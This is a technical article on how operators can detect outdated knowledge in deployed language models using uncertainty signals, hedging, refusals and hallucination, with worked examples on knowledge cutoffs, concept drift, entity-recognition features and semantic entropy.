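# Detecting outdated knowledge in deployed language models from uncertainty, hedging and hallucination

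## A fixed model in a changing world

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, and what it retains is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. After training stops, the model is deployed, often for many months. Meanwhile, companies release products, officials leave office and legislatures redraw electoral maps, so some of what the model learned stops being true. Detecting outdated knowledge means noticing this while the model is in use. One approach is to check the model's answers for signs such as uncertainty, hedging, refusals and made-up information.

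The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users do not change the weights. A developer who wants to learn from them trains and releases a new version. Until then, the service is an inference-only deployment, in which the model answers users but is not updated. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the model behind each ID stays constant for the lifetime of that ID. Aliases are convenience names that do not stay fixed in this way. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, they move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. An operator who calls a model by its alias may therefore see the answers change because the model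 changed, even if nothing in the world did.

Search tools and memory features add new text to the prompt but leave the model's weights unchanged. The added text makes up for some of the model's outdated knowledge, but only when a search runs and finds the right page.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends, as stated by its developer. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* reference page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026.

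### Two ways of being out of date

One way a model can go wrong on questions about the time after its cutoff is when they concern a new concept, meaning a person, product, event or word that nobody had written about before the cutoff. The Oxford essay gives the example of a coding assistant that finished training in January, while its users ask about a library (a package of ready-made code) that came out in March, so the model's weights contain no information about it.

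The prompt may instead concern a fact that has since changed, in which case the weights do hold information, but it is out of date. For example, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) presents a test of language models built around this reform. A model with an earlier cutoff will very likely answer 63 when asked how many provinces Vietnam has, because almost every training text on the subject gave that number.

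The answer 63 is stale, since it was correct only until the end of June 2025. If the coding assistant describes functions that the March library does not have, that is a confabulation, which was never correct. A gap in the weights might show in the output as hesitation, but the answer 63 does not come from a gap.

Machine learning has older names for the changes at work here. Write x for a prompt and y for its correct answer. The traffic that a model meets then follows a joint distribution

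P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) describes which prompts users send and P(y | x) describes which answer is correct for a given prompt. Input shift, which textbooks call covariate shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). (The "concept" in that phrase is the relation between question and answer. It has nothing to do with new concepts in the sense above.)

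The library is an example of input shift. No prompt mentions it in February, perhaps one in 500 does in April, and an operator can detect the new name just by counting the words in prompts. The provinces are an example of concept drift. Users may type exactly the same question at the same rate in June and July 2025, while the correct answer changes overnight from 63 to 34. No statistic computed from the prompts alone can detect this, because P(x) has not changed. Real cases are usually less clear-cut, because a reform that makes the news also makes people ask about it. A burst of questions about Vietnamese provinces would be a weak hint that something about them had changed. The term environmental drift covers every change in the world after training, whether or not users' questions change with it.

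The direct way to detect outdated answers is to compare them with the truth, but nobody does this routinely in a live service. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default eventually learns who did, so it can calculate how often its predictions were wrong. A chat model's operator does not learn the right answers this way, because users generally ask about things they do not know, and checking would mean paying someone to research each reply.

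Operators therefore rely on secondary signals, which they can compute from the output without knowing the correct answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Operators can also count hedges and refusals in the text, and sampling the same question repeatedly can reveal invented answers that contradict one another.

How often a model says "I don't know" can be a poor measure of what it knows. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. When the model had to pick one of four options, it was right 53.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it 96.4% of the time, and nearly all of its few remaining answers were correct. Treating every refusal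 as missing knowledge would therefore greatly overestimate how much the model didn't know.

### Where the cutoff lies

A model's knowledge has no single cutoff date, and developers themselves often give more than one. The April 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "training data cutoff", when the training data ends, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first is January 2026 and the second is August 2025. Its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the date up to which Anthropic trained the same model. A reader who sees only one of the two pages could misjudge the cutoff by five months.

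Outsiders can measure where a model's knowledge ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, which they define separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version with which the model aligns most closely. Their tool is perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens w₁ … w_N it is

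perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of each version through a model, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They did the same with 500 *New York Times* articles from each month up to July 2020. These articles accumulate over time but do not change after publication.

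For models trained on the Pile, an early open dataset, the method gave the expected date. Perplexity on Wikipedia dipped in March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, and perplexity on news rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. For RedPajama, perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2019, even though its training data includes a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

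To find out why, the researchers searched the training data for text resembling Wikipedia articles and matched each hit to the nearest monthly version. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it had arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers rely on. A new crawl collects whatever is online, including pages that copied a Wikipedia article years earlier and never updated it. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses many near-copies. One dataset kept two documents that differed only in spacing. Another, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org, but a model trained on it still aligned best with Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites had copied its articles.

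A comparison of two versions of the model Pythia supports this account. Pythia's training data, the Pile, deliberately includes three copies of its March 2020 Wikipedia. The Pythia version trained without those repetitions did not show the sharp dip and had an earlier effective cutoff. The effective cutoff seems to depend much more on how many copies of each version of a text the training data contains than on the date of the newest copy.

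*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 open models. In every model, the perplexity minimum fell before the end of the training data, by 2.71 years on average. The gap was six months for the Pile models and more than five years for OLMo2-7B. The researchers got much closer by giving each model the words "In [year] there" and finding the first year in which a present or future verb was likelier than "was" or "were". That year missed the end of the data by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method is meant to find the version that dominates the training data, so these results don't refute it, but they do show that the perplexity minimum shouldn't be read as the date on which the data stop.

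Because old text dominates the training data on superseded facts, a model may give a stale answer about a change that happened well before its stated cutoff. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew of the Vietnamese reform. When they asked these 20 which province an old address is now in, 14 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Models gave the new province more often when the question included a date after the reform, and some did so in every case.

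The stated date can also be wrong in the other direction. *FinCutBench* has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Li and colleagues plot a model's accuracy against the month the facts became public, and fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. They take the month when the curve reaches the low plateau as the boundary of the model's financial knowledge.

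| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Boundary measured by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 for some domains) | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 |

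Both OpenAI models answered questions about facts from after their stated cutoffs. OpenAI has disclosed that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026, which probably explains Astra's result. In contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's boundary was five months before the end of its training data, but this estimate is uncertain. It moved between July 2024 and April 2025 when the researchers resampled the questions.

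Even a well-measured knowledge boundary marks the end of a gradual decline. Haiku 5.5's performance began to decline on facts from October 2025 and reached its low level on facts from eight months later. Its boundary also depended on the subject. It was March 2026 for market price movements and August 2026 for economic policy. These results come from multiple-choice questions about finance, and the dates may well differ for other subjects.

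A model's statements about its own knowledge also may not match what its weights contain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt, the operator's instructions that precede a conversation, saying that the cutoff was November 2023, and the model gave the date, 15 November, and the place, San Francisco.

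They caution that the model may have guessed the date, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October. If it did not guess, its first reply denied something that the training data partly covered, and an operator who counts denials would be counting learned caution along with real ignorance. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also gives mixed evidence on this point, since the developer's date, the model's own claim and the measured date often differ.

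Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as the only strict upper limit on how recent the information in its weights can be. Evaluators who need questions about events that are certainly new to the model should therefore choose events after its release and check that the system prompt doesn't mention them, because operators sometimes add recent news there.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers can use such questions, along with others whose answers have not changed, to check whether a signal separates outdated answers from correct ones. Suppose a detector gives each answer an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags every answer that scores above 0.55. In a test, four outdated or invented answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and five correct answers score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

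Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.15, the detector would flag all four bad answers but also four of the five good ones.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the bad answer scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.70. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

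An average like this can hide large differences between topics. Suppose the first three bad answers were about the new library and the fourth, which scored 0.2, was "63 provinces". The AUROC is then 13/15, or 0.87, for the library answers alone, but only 1/5, well below chance, for the provinces answer.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare bad answers are. If 100 of 10,000 live answers are outdated, the detector with its threshold at 0.55 flags 75 of them and 1,980 correct answers.

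## How a change in the world reaches the output of a fixed model

A detector flags an outdated answer only if it gives that answer a high score. When the model's weights are fixed, an event in the world can raise that score only if it changes the prompts, because the prompt is the model's only input.

To make this exact, write M(a | x) for the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x. This probability stays the same for as long as the weights and settings do. A signal s(x, a) assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt and answer, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. (If a signal needs several sampled answers to the same prompt, a stands for the whole set.) The average signal for one prompt is

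m(x) = Σₐ M(a | x) · s(x, a),

and the average over all traffic is

S = Σₓ P(x) · m(x).

The correct answer y appears in neither formula. It does appear in the error rate,

E = Σₓ P(x) · [1 − M(y | x)].

If y changes for many prompts while P(x) stays the same, E can rise a great deal, but S does not move at all.

When the prompts do change, the size of the change limits how far the signal can move. Let P₀ be the distribution of prompts before the change and P₁ the distribution after it. The total variation distance between them is

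d = ½ Σₓ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|,

which is the share of traffic that would have to be replaced to turn one distribution into the other. The shift in the average signal is

S₁ − S₀ = Σₓ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] · m(x).

Some prompts gain share and others lose it. Shares add up to 1 in both periods, so the total gain equals the total loss, and each equals d. Since m(x) is never above 1, the gaining prompts add at most d to the average. Since m(x) is never below 0, the losing prompts cannot add anything. The average therefore rises by at most d, and swapping the two periods shows that it also falls by at most d:

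|S₁ − S₀| ≤ d.

The same steps show that the shift equals exactly d times the difference between the average signal on the prompts that gained share and the average on those that lost it. A large change in traffic therefore has no effect if the new prompts score the same, on average, as the ones they replaced.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a related theorem for a model that ranks shares and a second model that estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. The theorem limits how well a batch of these estimates can reveal that the market has changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for the old and new market, is at most ½(1 + δ), where δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of whole batches of inputs. If δ is zero, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for the mean, the median or any other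 summary of the estimates, however large the batch.

Sanderink also tried this on image recognition. With batches of 10,000 images, average uncertainty detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the images' correct labels changed, the AUROC was 0.500. The second result illustrates the theorem but hardly tests it, because identical images were bound to produce identical scores. A language model, by contrast, usually samples its answers at random, but this randomness contains no information about the world, so the limit still applies.

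The underlying idea is older, as Sanderink acknowledges. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), only changes in the inputs matter for monitoring without labels (known correct answers). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds that when the inputs and the correct answers change together, such monitoring can also detect this, by picking up the change in the inputs.

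### A football club replaces its coach

Suppose a football club replaces its coach after the model's training has ended. The model answers 10,000 prompts a day, and 100 of them are "Who coaches the club?" The model gives the old coach's name with an uncertainty score of 0.05, because its training texts consistently gave that name. Unrelated prompts average 0.20. Questions that name the new coach, about whom the model has no information, score 0.65. The table shows the traffic over four days.

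| Day | Prompts asking who coaches the club | Prompts naming the new coach | Outdated answers about the coach | Average score | Distance d from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1985 | 0 |
| Coach replaced, same prompts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.1985 | 0 |
| News makes more people ask | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0.1940 | 0.030 |
| Users start naming the new coach | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.2021 | 0.006 |

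On the second day, the error rate rises by one percentage point and the average uncertainty score stays the same. On the third day, the average score falls because the model answers the extra questions with little uncertainty. An operator who watches for rising uncertainty would mistake the fall for an improvement, although the model now gives four times as many outdated answers.

The average score rises only on the fourth day, when users name the new coach. By then there are fewer outdated answers, and the remaining 40 still score 0.05 each, so the rise comes entirely from the other 60 questions. The rise can still help an operator who looks at which prompts caused it, because a new name connected with the club is a reason to check what the model says about the club in general.

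The rise on the fourth day is 0.0036, within the limit of 0.006. A shift this small is invisible in any single prompt, and detecting it depends on the sample size and on how much traffic normally varies. Normal variation matters because comparing a rise with the limit doesn't show what caused it. School holidays can change the prompts, and therefore the signals, without making any answer false.

### Dates, documents and corrections

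The model's full input often contains more than the user's question, and this extra text can change the output even if users keep asking the same thing. The argument above still holds as long as x stands for the full input.

Many operators put the current date in the system prompt. Inputs from different days are then never identical, so d is 1 and the limit allows any shift. But the date contains no information about who the new coach is. A model might hedge more as the date moves further past its cutoff, but it would probably do so for clubs that kept their coach as well. The increase would then measure the time since training, not the number of facts that have changed. A date can still help if the model learned about a change but tends to give the older fact, as when Phan and Nguyen included a date later than the Vietnamese reform in their questions.

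Retrieved documents are more useful because their content can change when the world does. If a search returns a page about the club's new coach, the prompt contains the current answer. The model may then give the right name, or it may show more uncertainty because the page contradicts what it learned in training. An old page would instead support the outdated answer.

Users can also correct the model during a conversation, for example by replying that the coach left in May. The correction becomes part of the next input, so the model may apologise or change its answer. An operator can count these exchanges, but only users who think they know the answer will correct the model, and some of them will be wrong.

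A correction is in effect a late and unreliable label. *What Changed?* (2026) measured how late labels slow a drift detector on a stream of data. The detector took 1,300 samples to detect a change in the correct answers when labels arrived without delay, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. Changes in the inputs took no longer to detect, because that part of the method uses no labels.

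Sanderink concludes that, in general, a monitor needs information about outcomes to work when only the correct answers change. In the share-ranking model, a monitor that used early, partial returns reached an AUROC of 0.796. Averages of the uncertainty estimates reached about 0.55 at recognising days when the model did badly.

### A new name inside the model

The coach example assumed that an unfamiliar name raises the uncertainty score, but this depends on how the model processes the name. The new coach's name is split into tokens, most or all of which appeared in other names during training. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. Early layers combine the parts of a name in the hidden state of its last token. Later layers retrieve facts connected with the name, such as a player's team, and move them to the position where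 the answer begins.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked in a model's hidden states for signs that it recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers can then see what kind of text activates each feature.

The researchers took tens of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked the models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, and the reverse. They then ranked the features by their lowest result across the four types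 of entity and chose the top ones.

One feature was active mainly on known entities and another mainly on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and the second to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These features were clearest in the middle layers. They had almost no correlation with token probability, which suggests that they did not only reflect how predictable the tokens were.

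The test closest to the problem of outdated knowledge used 283 song titles from after the models' cutoff.

| Model | New titles that activated the unknown-entity feature | New titles that activated the known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but between a quarter and almost half of the new titles did not activate the unknown-entity feature. Many songs have ordinary phrases as titles, so some of the titles may have appeared in the training data with another meaning, as Ferrando and colleagues concede. The same would be true of the names of many new products and companies.

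To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the chat versions of the models were answering. Without intervention, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it had learned nothing about, was born in Berlin. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model replied that it couldn't find any information about him. Across 100 questions for each type of entity, this raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature also reduced the later layers' attention to the name, which suggests how the feature prevents the model from retrieving facts.

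The effects on refusal were weaker in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened one another as the model answered. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further.

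When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model said basketball. The researchers could make the model name a sport for Batkin by activating the known-answer features. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

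### Names that only seem familiar

If recognising a name switches off the default refusal, a model can answer wrongly when it recognises the name but doesn't know the answer. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread article, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

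The same could happen with things that appeared after the cutoff. Suppose the club's new coach is a retired star whose playing career is covered heavily in the training data. Her tactics as a coach are entirely new, but her name may be enough to keep the model from refusing a question about them. A new version of an old product could have the same effect. In both cases, the prompts change as users start asking about something new, but the signals may barely change.

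The old question, "Who coaches the club?", should not activate the unfamiliar-name features, because the club is well known. These features reflect whether the model can recall facts about something, not whether the facts are still true.

An informal replication posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, shows that the same technique can transfer wrong information. The base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no chat training, ranked Dubai first when asked in Arabic for the city of the Eiffel Tower. Transferring the Eiffel Tower's features to a made-up tower raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%. In English, transferring Jordan's features to Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely answer.

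The post's experiments did not reveal a default refusal, which is unsurprising in a base model. They also did not reveal a small group of features responsible for recognition. Removing the 4,697 features specific to the Jordan prompt reduced the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did removing the same number of randomly chosen features.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the default more directly. Earlier question sets often combined easy questions from before the cutoff with questions from after it, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to not knowing the answer or to a recent date. Kazei's 784 questions therefore include 153 on obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

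Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two thirds of the obscure questions but refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on the 488 questions from after the cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that signs of a date beyond its cutoff seem to trigger refusals. The year can't fully explain the refusals, though, because the model refused only 37% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Among these failed questions, its hidden state predicted refusals 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the question's wording did.

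Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei takes this as a sign of a default towards refusal, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The figure alone doesn't show whether the model was reacting to unfamiliar names or to the years. Kazei suggests that the default depends on training after the initial phase. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, whereas the Qwen3 report describes no such step. The three models in the study have only 1.7 to 3 billion weights, so current flagship models may behave differently.

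If the default does vary this way, the same new name will produce refusals in one model and confabulations in another. An operator who switches models would then have to measure the normal refusal rate again, and counting refusals might miss most new names in a model like Qwen3-1.7B.

A model may also answer a question even when its hidden state indicates that the question is unanswerable. In the LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a simple classifier could tell from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state whether a question was answerable, with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

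An operator with access to the hidden states might therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar to the model even when the output text doesn't show it. But the model also computes its hidden states from the input, so the limit derived above applies to them. If the input is only "Who coaches the club?", the hidden states are the same the day before the coach leaves and the day after.

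## Numerical uncertainty on questions about new things

In the football example, questions that named the new coach had an uncertainty score of 0.65. An operator can calculate such a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, or can ask the model how confident it is. The operator hopes that, when a question concerns something new, the model will spread its probability over many guesses or report low confidence.

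*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's confidence in one answer from its uncertainty, which is a property of the whole distribution over possible answers. Many researchers treat the two as opposites. A model that gives Paris a probability of 0.6 as the capital of France is 60% confident in Paris, but its uncertainty also depends on how it divides the other 40% among Lyon, Toulouse and the rest.

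### Token entropy and log-probability

Before it writes each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely these probabilities are spread. At position t it is

H_t = −Σᵥ p_t(v) · ln p_t(v),

where v runs through the vocabulary. Suppose the model is about to write a coach's surname and three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.80. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and ln 3, or 1.10, if all three were equally likely. Averaging H_t over all the tokens gives a single figure for the answer.

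Anyone who runs an open model has the full distribution. *LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) presents a free tool that calculates entropy from it without labelled data. In a test on a small model, the opening of the US Declaration of Independence had an average entropy of 1.70, which rose to 6.33 when the words were in reverse order.

The commercial APIs from OpenAI and DeepSeek return only an incomplete list of token log-probabilities, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). The paper assigns the missing probability to a single "other" token, so its entropy values are probably slightly too low.

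Sequence log-probability uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote. For an answer s of N tokens to a prompt x, it is

log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x).

Long answers have lower total log-probabilities than short ones even when the model is equally confident in both, so researchers usually divide by the number of tokens, as they do for perplexity.

The average can hide the uncertainty that matters. Suppose a model answers a question about the new coach's previous club in a sentence of 20 tokens. Nineteen of them are predictable and have a probability of 0.99 each, but the token that identifies the club has a probability of only 0.10. The average log-probability is

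(19 · ln 0.99 + ln 0.10) / 20 ≈ −0.125,

or about 88% per token, although the model was close to guessing the club. One remedy is to look only at the point where the answer begins. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) uses the probability of the first answer token, along with the gap between the two likeliest tokens at that point.

### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities also depend on wording. "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore calculated entropy over meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

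They first sampled ten answers to the same question, with the model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. A second language model then compared the answers. If each of two answers implied the other in the context of the question, they went into the same group. Finally, the researchers added up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescaled the totals so that they summed to 1, and calculated

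SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) · ln P(c | x).

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, sets P(c | x) to the share of sampled answers in each group, so an operator can calculate it from text alone, without token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose an operator asks ten times which club the new coach worked for before. The model has no information about her and names five clubs, twice each. Each meaning has a share of 0.2, so the discrete semantic entropy is

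−5 · 0.2 · ln 0.2 = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

The model gives the old coach's name all ten times it is asked who coaches the club. All ten answers have the same meaning, so that meaning has a share of 1 and the semantic entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

Refusals also lower semantic entropy. If the model declines six times in the first case and names four different clubs in the other four, the score falls to 1.23. If it declines all ten times, the score is 0, because the refusals all mean the same thing. An operator who uses semantic entropy to find new concepts therefore needs to count refusals separately.

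### A figure from the model itself

The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) does this both before and after the model answers. The first request shows the model a question and asks how likely it is to answer correctly, without letting it try. The model answers in a second request. A third request shows it the question and its answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct.

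| Measure | What the operator needs | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens at each position, or at least the likeliest ones | None beyond the calculation |
| Sequence log-probability | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | None beyond the calculation |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and a way to group them; token probabilities are optional | About ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
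| Stated confidence | Text only | Usually one more request |

### What semantic entropy can detect

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. They drew 400 test questions from each and left out the background passages that some datasets included, since the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which gave 30 combinations of model and dataset.

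Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, reached 0.691. A method that shows the model its other sampled answers and then asks whether its main answer is true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.687, and did worse on questions from datasets it wasn't trained on. This matters for new concepts because an operator can't collect labelled questions about them in advance.

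The researchers also applied the discrete version to 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people without extensive online biographies. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim could answer and had GPT-4 answer each one three more times. Semantic entropy again separated true claims from false ones better than the two baselines.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of what it learned in training. Such errors still counted as wrong answers in their tests, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example of a consistent error, in which five sampled answers had the same wrong meaning and the semantic entropy was 0.

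When a model invents an answer about a new product, the answer can vary from one sample to the next or stay the same. If the model gives a different release year each time, semantic entropy will be high. But if the product's name strongly suggests one answer, the model may invent that answer every time. Superseded facts are also likely to produce consistent errors. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the usual output signals isolates outdated knowledge.

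### High entropy when the model knows the answer

A model asked ten times to name a French city might name five cities twice each. The semantic entropy would be 1.61, the same as for the five invented clubs, even though every answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to distinguish this kind of spread from spread caused by missing knowledge.

Wording can have the same effect on token entropy. In one of their examples, when LLaMA 2 was asked which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to, all its answers gave the industrial sector in slightly different words. Ordinary entropy flagged the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

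Grouping answers by meaning introduces its own errors. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The answers are compatible, but "1998" doesn't imply the exact date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation.

In live traffic, average entropy might rise because more users are asking for gift ideas or short stories. An operator who wants to find missing knowledge should therefore compare similar questions, preferably factual ones with a single short answer.

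Entropy is also a poor guide to which questions have answers that change over time. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) tested this on 200 questions with permanent answers and 200 with changeable ones. For most models, perplexity and average token entropy correlated only mildly with whether the answer could change. Asking the models directly worked noticeably better.

### Real questions from after the cutoff

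Few measurements compare these signals on real questions from before and after a model's cutoff. Kazei provides one of the most direct, for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Questions | Number | Average log-probability per token | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts from before the cutoff | 143 | −0.120 | 88.7% |
| Obscure facts from before the cutoff | 153 | −0.149 | 86.2% |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 488 | −0.145 | 86.5% |

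The model was slightly less confident on questions about events after the cutoff than on well-known older facts, but about as confident as on obscure older ones. Low confidence may therefore reflect a difficult question rather than a new subject. Confidence was also a weak sign of error. Correct answers averaged about −0.10 and the rest about −0.15, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

Refusals complicate the comparison because this model refused only post-cutoff questions. The five most confident refusals had average log-probabilities between −0.04 and −0.06, about the same as the five most confident wrong answers. Refusals in standard phrases use predictable tokens, so sequence log-probability can be high even when the model declines to answer. The post-cutoff average combines these refusals with attempted answers, so it could hide lower confidence in the attempted answers.

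The dates in the question set are also imperfect. Of the questions classed as post-cutoff, 107 have recorded dates before Kazei's stated cutoff for the set. In science, the model was more accurate on the post-cutoff questions (42.0%) than on the older ones (28.7%), apparently because it had already learned about some of the newer companies and products. Both problems probably make the difference between old and new questions look smaller than it is.

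*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) provides some evidence that token probabilities respond to new events. It tests models trained only on historical text by measuring their bits per byte on descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. Bits per byte is low when a model predicts a text well. It began to rise for events around each model's cutoff and was higher overall for events after it.

This measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, not how uncertain it is about its own answers. Descriptions of later events may also mention technology and use vocabulary that a model with training data ending in 1913 has never encountered. An operator could still apply the idea by calculating the perplexity of users' prompts, if the service provides probabilities for input tokens. Unusually high values might point to new names before the model answers.

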